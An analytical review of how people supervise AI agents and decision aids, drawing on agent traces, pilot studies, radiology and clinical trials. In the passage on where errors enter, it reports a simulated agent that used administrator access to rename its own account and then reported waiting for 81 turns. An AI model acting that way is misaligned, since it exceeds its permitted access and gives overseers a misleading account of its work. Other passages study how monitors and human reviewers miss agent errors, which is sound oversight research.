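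Zhou and colleagues tested confirmation at every step only in simulation, not with participants. They also simulated confirmations at random points. Tasks took longer with very few or very many confirmations than with a moderate number, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one.

The simulated agent also leaves several things untested. Its accuracy was fixed and known to the scheduler, while a real agent's accuracy must be estimated and varies between websites. The model also rules out an agent that responds to a correction with a new plan containing new errors, or that recovers from a mistake by itself, though a real agent may do either. Actions were clearly right or wrong, whereas a real agent may choose a slightly more expensive hotel in a better location. Time was the only penalty, so the results don't show whether intermediate confirmation leaves fewer errors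 in the finished work. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

### Finding the error in the record

A confirmation point helps only if the person can see what went wrong. Agents usually provide a trace, a running record of their plans, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. In three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well people find errors in these traces.

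In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit plans, intervene and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task.

The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because of a prompt from the program and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. One participant added side dishes to the pizza order and believed the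 trace, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Eight of the 12 wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment. Waiting time matters least to users who leave the agent running, and they most need a record that is easy to read.

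The second study tried three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to the supporting screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification, though they took longest with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

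People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of actions can still include a misread price, and the flowchart, which showed the sequence most clearly, had the lowest detection rate. Yet participants felt lost when a display showed the steps out of context.

The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong.

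| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Seconds taken when the person caught an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when the person accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of judgment imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. With the new interface, people who caught an error did so faster, though with so few participants the true effect could be zero, and people who missed one were more confident.

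The green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met appeared with a tick. An automatically generated checklist could have the same fault. Participants also had more help than most users, since they knew that some answers were wrong, had about five minutes for each, and could search the web.

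The last two studies tested how well people review the record of a finished run, not how well they approve actions one by one. The results still give some reason to doubt step-by-step approval, because people missed nearly half of the wrong answers even with the whole record in front of them, and someone who sees one action at a time has less information about how the parts fit together.

### Where the error entered

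In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague its question, still addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

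Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* to show that a failure can appear long after its cause. Someone who looks only at the end of the run sees an agent that waits too long, and may blame the waiting or the colleague who did not reply. A better rule about when to give up would have ended the run sooner, but the code would still be missing and the account would still have the wrong name.

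Researchers examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on research questions. For each run, an AI model read the whole record and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

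People had already labelled the decisive step in the same 88 runs, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The original error came before that step in 37 runs, at that step in 40 and after it in 11. When the error came earlier, the plan or the list of known facts usually contained a wrong assumption, and the decisive step followed from it. The human labels may still be correct, because correcting the later step might have saved the run. But a reviewer who corrects only that step leaves the wrong assumption in place, and it can cause another error.

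The systems tried to correct themselves in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by making a new plan or another attempt, but they never fully removed the original error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, and the systems repeated the same loop with slight variations.

Early errors seem to be a reason for early confirmation, as in the scheduling experiment, but they can be hard to recognise when they occur. In 68 of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. The evidence was already there when the error entered in only 32 of these runs. In the other 36 it appeared later, when a reviewer who had approved the early step might no longer be thinking about it. Agents acted on the evidence in just 7 of the 68 runs. A later checkpoint is therefore more useful if the reviewer compares new observations with the plan and assumptions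 she approved earlier.

An AI model made the annotations, and nobody has yet measured whether people would agree with them. All the runs had failed, so they do not show how often early errors turn out to be harmless. According to the annotations, human review could have reached the error in 31 of the 95 runs, and an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have reached it in 70. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with either safeguard, so these figures are judgments based on the records, not detection rates.

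### How people supervise agents at work

People who use agents every day tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default.

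Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method as users gain experience, from approving actions beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention.

The first trend could also come from approval fatigue, in which users approve requests without considering them, or switch them off, because there are so many. If a task takes 200 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends more than half an hour on approvals, most of them for harmless actions. The vigilance research gives reasons to expect her attention to fade. But Anthropic's figures cannot separate fatigue from well-founded trust, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been less cautious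 from the start than those who gave up earlier.

The interruption rate also does not measure the share of errors that people catch, which would require a count of the turns that contained an error. Some interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent was also improving during those months, so this does not show that fewer interventions caused better results.

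When other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, people took some part in 87% of the actions, compared with only 67% on the most complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, step-by-step approval is most common where a person could most easily check the result at the end. A Claude model classified the actions from what it could see of each one, so it may have missed reviews that happened later or elsewhere.

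The agent can also decide when to stop and ask the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions take up the user's attention only when the agent is uncertain. They do not help when the agent is confident but wrong, as with the date in the hotel booking. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

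By August 2026, Anthropic had changed the default in Claude Code so that an automated check replaces the user's approval in most plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way. Anthropic says the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its own tests. The company has an interest in that result, but the claim is plausible if the reviewers were approving long series of requests.

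An automated reviewer can be too lenient as well. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had AI models from more than 13 families judge whether agents had completed tasks on websites, on computers and with robots. The models tended to approve flawed work, and some detected as few as half of the failures. Having them describe what good work on the task would look like before judging the run raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points. Judging whether a whole task succeeded is harder than judging whether one command is dangerous, so these rates may not apply to Anthropic's check.

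### Actions that nobody can undo

A check before an action is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm. Let e be the chance that the action is wrong, h the reviewer's detection rate, L the loss that she avoids by stopping it now instead of repairing it later, and c the cost of checking. Leaving false rejections aside, the check is worthwhile when

e × h × L > c

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each check takes 15 seconds. If the agent is editing a document that would take five minutes to restore, a check saves 3.6 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of 40 hours of work, the same check saves about 29 minutes on average. The check saves more in the second case because no later check could recover the lost work, not because the reviewer catches more errors.

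She should also reject an irreversible action on weaker evidence than she would need to reject a reversible one. If she stops an email by mistake, it goes out a few minutes late, but nobody can recall a harmful email once it is sent.

The time-based schedule doesn't account for this difference, because it is based only on the minutes needed to redo a step. For an agent that is 99% accurate, it may require only one confirmation, at the end, even if the third step deletes a file. Its confirmations also come after the actions they cover. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

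Such checks need not be frequent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user would review 8 actions out of 1,000. At 15 seconds each, this would take two minutes, while approving all 1,000 would take more than four hours. The share may be much higher in other kinds of work, since software development accounted for nearly half of the sample and programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files.

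Someone also has to classify the actions correctly, and whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. An administrator could have restored the renamed account in the software company in seconds, but nobody noticed the change, so the account kept the wrong name. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have corrected the name, because the account belonged to a system outside the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent may also repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. In their sample, restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have made the same mistake again.

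A check before an irreversible action must therefore cover the earlier steps that led to the action as well as the action itself. When the agent asks to pay for the aquarium passes, it may have filled in the payment form correctly but decided to buy them based on a youth price it invented. The request would be more useful if it showed the prices behind the decision, the page each came from and anything the agent had assumed, taken where possible from the websites rather than from the agent's description. The user also needs a way to correct the agent. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked to be able to tell the agent what to do instead, rather than only accept or reject the action.

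## Letting the person work on the problem before the machine advises

When a user approves an agent's payment or checks a finished diagnosis, her thinking starts from the machine's answer. If she works on the problem first, she has her own answer to compare with the machine's, and she may have noticed facts the machine didn't use, but this takes up some of the time the machine could have saved her. An early experiment with airline pilots tested the effect of showing a computer's solution at the start, only on request, or not at all.

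### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how pilots change a route during a flight, for example to get around a storm. Thirty commercial pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of airline flying, each used one of three versions of a planning program, ten to a version. After about an hour and a half of training, they all worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

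Every version showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map. It also worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time for any route. The versions differed in where the routes came from:

- Sketching only: the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- Routes on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer would find the shortest route within them.
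- Automatic suggestion: the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route free of forecast turbulence and rain as soon as the case opened.

The researchers chose Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated forecasts as certain, so it was brittle whenever a forecast might be wrong. It proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, in a region where summer storms can grow quickly. In the other cases, every route the pilots chose was acceptable, though some took more time and fuel.

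| Pilots out of ten who | Sketching only | Routes on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: chose the faster, northern side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: chose the slightly faster, northern side | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 2, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The southern storm looked smaller, but a plane passing south of it would meet headwinds, while one passing north would have tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map. The early suggestion was an advantage here because the computer in the other versions found the northern route, so a pilot could choose well without thinking about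 the wind.

Case 3 is the one that later researchers remember. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which means four pilots against one. If the two designs were equally risky, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 30% of such experiments. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, and one out of ten with a rate of up to 45%. The difference between three pilots and four gives no useful information about whether an unrequested suggestion does more harm than a requested one. The differences in Cases 1 and 2 are statistically significant, but Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choices in Case 3.

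The sketching-only pilots also never received a suggested route. The experiment therefore compares no advice with early advice and with advice on request. It does not show what would have happened if the pilots had sketched a route before seeing the computer's.

### Planning one leg at a time

Case 1 shows more clearly how sketching affected the pilots. All 30 pilots decided to pass north of a storm on the way from Portland to the Chicago area. The computer's route turned towards the destination early and passed close to the forecast storm. Six of the ten sketching-only pilots stayed farther north.

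A pilot who sketched his own route had to choose each leg. At one navigation point he could either turn early or continue past the storm, and he zoomed in on the map to decide. There he could see how close the early turn came to the storm, which led him to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes, 18 looked at the whole route on a map of the country and concluded that it was fine.

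Building a plan in steps made pilots examine a doubtful choice while the relevant evidence was on the screen. Approving a machine's steps would not necessarily have the same effect, because the reviewer can remain passive.

Planning in steps can reveal a local danger, but it can also lead a pilot to miss a better overall plan. In Case 3, it led one sketching-only pilot to the poor eastern route, although no computer had suggested it. He picked each navigation point by choosing the option farther from the nearest bad weather. Each choice was sensible on its own, but together they took him between the two severe storms. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole, and he said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another pilot in the group flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

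In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching-only pilots and three of those who could request routes. Several produced the western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third. They then chose the computer's route without examining the storms beside it as critically. One said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western route to the plan he had just chosen.

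For this reason, Layton and colleagues thought the label "overreliance" too shallow to guide a designer. A manager who counted the alternatives each pilot explored would have rated this group the most careful of the three. But these pilots held the western route to a standard that they did not apply to the suggestion.

This account of the pilots' reasoning is plausible, but it rests on what the pilots said as they worked, and the researchers formed part of it after seeing the results. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they admit that they overlooked the forecast's importance in Case 1, much as the pilots did.

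Case 4 shows that choosing differently from the computer is not always a mistake. A southern route from Albuquerque to New Orleans took three minutes longer than the northern one but stayed farther from a storm that was moving north-east. A third of the pilots thought the extra safety was worth the time.

### Dispatchers and military planners

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help to plan and reroute flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. It concludes that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect a person's decision if it comes early in her evaluation of the problem, because it influences how she sees the situation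 and judges the alternatives.

The 30 pilots appear to be those of the earlier experiment, so the only new participants in the 1997 paper are the dispatchers, who used the same program. The paper is therefore better evidence that the effect is not limited to pilots than that it would occur with other tasks or machines.

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder studied a program of the same name that uses military intelligence to list the ways an enemy might arrange its forces. Nine Air Force and nine Army participants listed possible arrangements for three scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel's list was flawed because it omitted every arrangement in which the enemy defended all possible approaches.

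Each participant used three methods, one per scenario. With two of them, the participant made a list by hand before seeing Weasel's, and then either chose between the two lists or revised his own. With the third method, he saw Weasel's list first. Two army experts scored all the lists.

Weasel improved scores on average. The gain was significant for the 13 less experienced participants but not for the five experts. In the scenario where Weasel's list was flawed, the list did not significantly change the average score, but five participants repeated its omission (elsewhere the paper says three). Four of the five had made their own list first.

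Four of the five people who repeated the computer's omission had worked on the problem first. Two of the three methods had people work first, so about two-thirds of these cases would be expected to come from those methods even if the order made no difference. The numbers are too small to show that working first did harm, but there is no evidence that it protected anyone. Only one participant made the same omission when working by hand, so most of the four seem to have had a better list of their own and given it up when they saw the computer's. Three of the five were experts, although the study included only five experts.

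Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be a less dangerous failure than a single risky recommendation. But the omission may be harder to notice. A pilot who has studied the weather can see that a suggested route runs between two storms, but a planner comparing two lists may not think about what is missing from the one he prefers.

### Advice that comes later, or only on request

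More recent experiments have studied these arrangements as "cognitive forcing functions", which are features of a program that make the user think before accepting its advice. The program may record her judgement before showing any advice, make her wait for the advice, or give it only when she asks.

Recording the person's judgement before the machine advises shows whether she later changed her mind. Delaying the advice gives her time to think, but she may simply wait for it. Giving advice only on request lets her work alone on the cases she finds easy, but if she always asks at once, she still gets the machine's answer first.

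*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three with 199 participants. They tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing one ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI. Participants with a forcing function accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the explanation immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

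Buçinca and colleagues measured each participant's need for cognition, which is how much a person generally likes effortful thinking. On average, people with a higher need for cognition gained more from the forcing functions. A hospital that introduced forcing functions might therefore help its most thoughtful doctors more than the ones who tend to accept whatever the program recommends.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, includes the view that professionals in medicine or law may accept some extra effort from such designs, while users of consumer products usually abandon systems that demand it. A short experiment cannot test this opinion, because paid participants cannot switch to a more convenient program.

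*When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) recommends caution for another reason. The idea that a moment's deliberate thought can solve a hard problem sounds like a claim of "small nudge, big effect". Thinking for longer helps only people who know enough to find the error. The pilots in Case 3 knew about Texas thunderstorms, but someone who cannot estimate the carbohydrates in a meal will not learn how during a short wait.

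A later variant leaves part of the work to the person even after the machine advises. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments with partial explanations, which support only part of the machine's answer. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Participants in both received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. As in the maze experiments, though, ordinary participants could check the answers without help.

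### Radiologists who answered first

Most participants in such experiments are not specialists, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, doing a task from their own job. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI model showed its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if that confidence was at least 60%.

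Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked a button to see the output and could revise them. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had given it. They deliberately included X-rays on which that panel disagreed.

| Measure | AI output shown at once | Own answer first |
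|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI had flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearest findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearest findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

The panel's verdict is most reliable in the two rows on the clearest findings, because radiologists usually agree on those. In those rows, radiologists who answered first did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Since the AI was right far more often, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

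Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. A person who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%, more than either group. The error rates for present and absent findings are more informative, but they were also similar between the groups. The group that saw the AI's output immediately missed 16% of the findings that were present and marked 8% of the absent ones as present, compared with 17% and 9% for the group that answered first.

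The red triangles provide better evidence that the early output influenced people. When the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, just too low for a triangle, radiologists who saw the output at once marked the finding as present 20% of the time. When it was between 60% and 65%, they did so 48% of the time. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the rate rose from 25% to 40%. Some increase is natural, because the AI is more confident when the signs are clearer. The larger increase among those who saw the output at once suggests that the triangle had an effect. Psychologists call this anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

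The effect appeared mainly in findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists who saw its output at once agreed with it 76% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. For findings that needed immediate treatment, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the results, and with only 19 participants, it needs confirmation.

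Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier studies with non-specialists. Green and Chen found that people made slightly better predictions if they recorded their own before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and others ran a similar experiment and found neither anchoring nor a difference in performance.

### The cost of a first answer

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and 65 of those revisions were to agree with the AI. Those 65 were about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI had disagreed.

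The published averages allow an estimate of how often the radiologists should have deferred to the AI. A finding is either present or absent, so whenever the radiologist and the AI disagree, one of them is right. After the radiologists revised their answers, they still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists on 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. By the panel's standard, this was under-reliance on a large scale. The radiologists had avoided anchoring on the AI's answers, but many of them may have anchored on their own first answers.

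People may stick with their first answer for several reasons. Reconsidering a finished X-ray reading takes effort, especially with 33 findings on the form. People also look for evidence that supports what they have already decided. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Kirkebøen and others in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even though reversals improved the results.

Radiologists in this group also rated the AI's advice as less useful, which is understandable if they thought they had finished by the time it arrived. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because a disagreement between two separate judgements is a good reason to ask a third person.

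The expected delay did not appear. The two groups' average times were almost equal, though individual radiologists ranged from little more than a minute per X-ray to over six. With so few people, a small delay could have gone unnoticed. A simpler explanation is that both groups had to examine the X-ray. Where checking an answer is much quicker than finding one, working first has to take longer. If an operator needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault but three to check the program's diagnosis, a rule that she must always work first adds at least seven minutes per fault. Fogliato and colleagues note that other forcing functions had improved decisions but taken extra time.

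Whether the time is well spent depends on what happens when the two answers differ. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, and the program is right in 18 of those.

The doctor gets 80 cases right if she always keeps her first answer and 90 if she always accepts the program's, which is no better than using the program alone. To do better, she must settle at least 19 of the 26 disagreements correctly. If she answered before seeing the advice, the 74 cases in which they agree need little further attention, since the shared answer is right in 97% of them.

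She could also pass the disagreements to a colleague who sees neither answer, which would require 26 extra examinations. If the colleague is right in 80% of them, the total rises to about 93 correct answers. But the disputed cases may well be harder than average. If the colleague is right in only 60% of them, the total is about 88, which is lower than if the hospital had accepted the program's answer every time.

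## Having the machine criticise the person's decision

A radiologist who records her own answer before seeing the machine's still has to compare the two herself. A critiquing system is a program that does this comparison for her. It examines her decision and interrupts only if it finds a possible error. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the machine reviews the person's work, and she does that work without an early suggestion to influence her.

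### How a program criticises a plan

An expert system takes a description of a problem and computes a solution. A critiquing system also takes the user's own solution, finished or partial, and comments on it (Irandoust, 2006, *Critiquing systems for decision support*).

*Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) describes a program that works out its own solution to at least part of the problem and compares it with the user's. The program then decides which differences are worth raising and looks for an explanation that disturbs the user's plan as little as possible. For example, if a doctor prescribes one antibiotic and the program would have chosen another that works equally well, it should not comment, but it should if the patient is allergic to the doctor's choice.

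A program can also evaluate parts of a plan without having a solution of its own. To warn about an allergy, it needs only the prescription and the patient's list of allergies. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, calls this the analytical approach, and calls comparing two solutions the differential approach. He argued that a critiquing system can therefore be useful in fields where nobody knows enough to build a complete expert system. But he thought critiquing systems were typically harder to build than ordinary expert systems for the same task, because they must respond sensibly to many different plans instead of producing a single good plan.

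The idea developed largely in medicine. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller's ATTENDING commented on doctors' plans for anaesthesia. ONCOCIN, from the Stanford group behind MYCIN, originally recommended cancer treatments. In 1983, Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted it to criticise the doctor's own treatment plan. Hagglund writes that researchers in the MYCIN tradition had recognised a need to resolve conflicts between a program that gave advice and a reasonably competent user. Another program, HELP, monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when it found a reason not to give a treatment. By 1991, van der Lei had shown that existing patient records contained enough data to generate useful criticism, so doctors would not have to type everything into a separate program, as they had with MYCIN.

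Some critiquing systems wait until the user has finished, while others comment as she works. If a doctor leaves tuberculosis off her list of possible infections, a program that reads the list can point this out before she chooses a drug. A program that receives only the prescription might detect that the drug would not treat tuberculosis, but it could not determine whether she had ruled the disease out or forgotten it. Criticising intermediate conclusions therefore makes errors easier to locate, but it also interrupts the doctor more often and requires her to record those conclusions where the program can read them.

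### Antibodies in the blood bank

Blood banks are a good place to test this kind of criticism because the work consists of many small conclusions. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist checks whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. She mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells, each with a known set of antigens, the molecules that antibodies attach to. If a sample does not react, she can usually rule out antibodies against its antigens. She continues until the remaining antibodies explain the reactions she has seen.

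Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who solved such cases with a critiquing system and a control group who had no decision support. Their fuller account, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), lists four kinds of error that the program monitored:

- errors of commission and omission, such as ruling out an antibody that the tests did not exclude, or failing to rule out one that they did
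- failure to complete the standard procedure
- an answer that conflicted with the data collected
- an answer that was unlikely given how common the various antibodies are.

The program criticised both intermediate and final conclusions. For example, if a technologist wrongly ruled out the antibody the patient had, she could learn of the mistake before it led her to the wrong answer.

Technologists who used the critiquing system made no misdiagnoses in three of the four cases. Their misdiagnosis rate across all four was far lower than the control group's, and a difference that large would occur by chance fewer than five times in a million.

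The study included one case that the program was not fully competent to handle. This was presumably the case in which misdiagnoses remained, and it showed only a trend towards improvement. Guerlain and colleagues found this encouraging, because people often fail to recover from the faulty reasoning of a brittle system that does part of the task for them. Their explanation is that a user who is already doing the task has a basis for judging the program's comments. The result fits that explanation but does not establish it, since a trend in one case may be due to chance.

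The control group had no decision support, so the experiment shows that criticism is better than no help, but not that it is more useful than the same knowledge presented as a recommendation or a checklist. The program also commented on the final answers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from criticism of the intermediate steps.

### AI Consult

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used the same idea on a much larger scale. Clinical officers see most of its patients. They have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they treat everything from colds to heart disease.

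Penda's program, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the patient's electronic record, such as the tests ordered or the diagnosis, the program sends the record so far to the model. The clinician then sees one of three signals:

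- a green tick, if the model has found no problem
- a yellow bell, which she can open or ignore
- a red pop-up, which she must acknowledge before she continues, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

A case reported in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) shows how such a comment can help. A clinical officer thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The program showed a yellow message advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. The program had drawn her attention to a number already in the record, but it had not diagnosed the defect.

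Penda had first considered running the check only when a clinician sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. This is a practical reason to criticise earlier steps, even before anyone has acted on them.

Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The total in the abstract is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians judged the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the program. The table covers the main study period, March and April. The error rates are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions in the paper.

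| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

All four reductions were statistically significant. But about half of the visits in which the clinician had the program still contained a treatment error by the panel's standard.

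The physicians judged written records, and the program also encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The panel's ratings were also imprecise, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance.

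Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Clinicians with the program spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

The study was not independent. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis and reporting. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda, which had built the program. The random assignment and blinded ratings protect somewhat against bias, but an independent test was still needed.

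### A trial that measured patients' health

A separate trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began four days after that study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. The paper's authors include three of the Penda staff behind the earlier study, but nobody from OpenAI.

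The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the decrease appears only after the adjustment.

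The adjustment is reasonable, because the mix of clinics differed greatly between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group. But the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, about 14 times as many as the trial enrolled.

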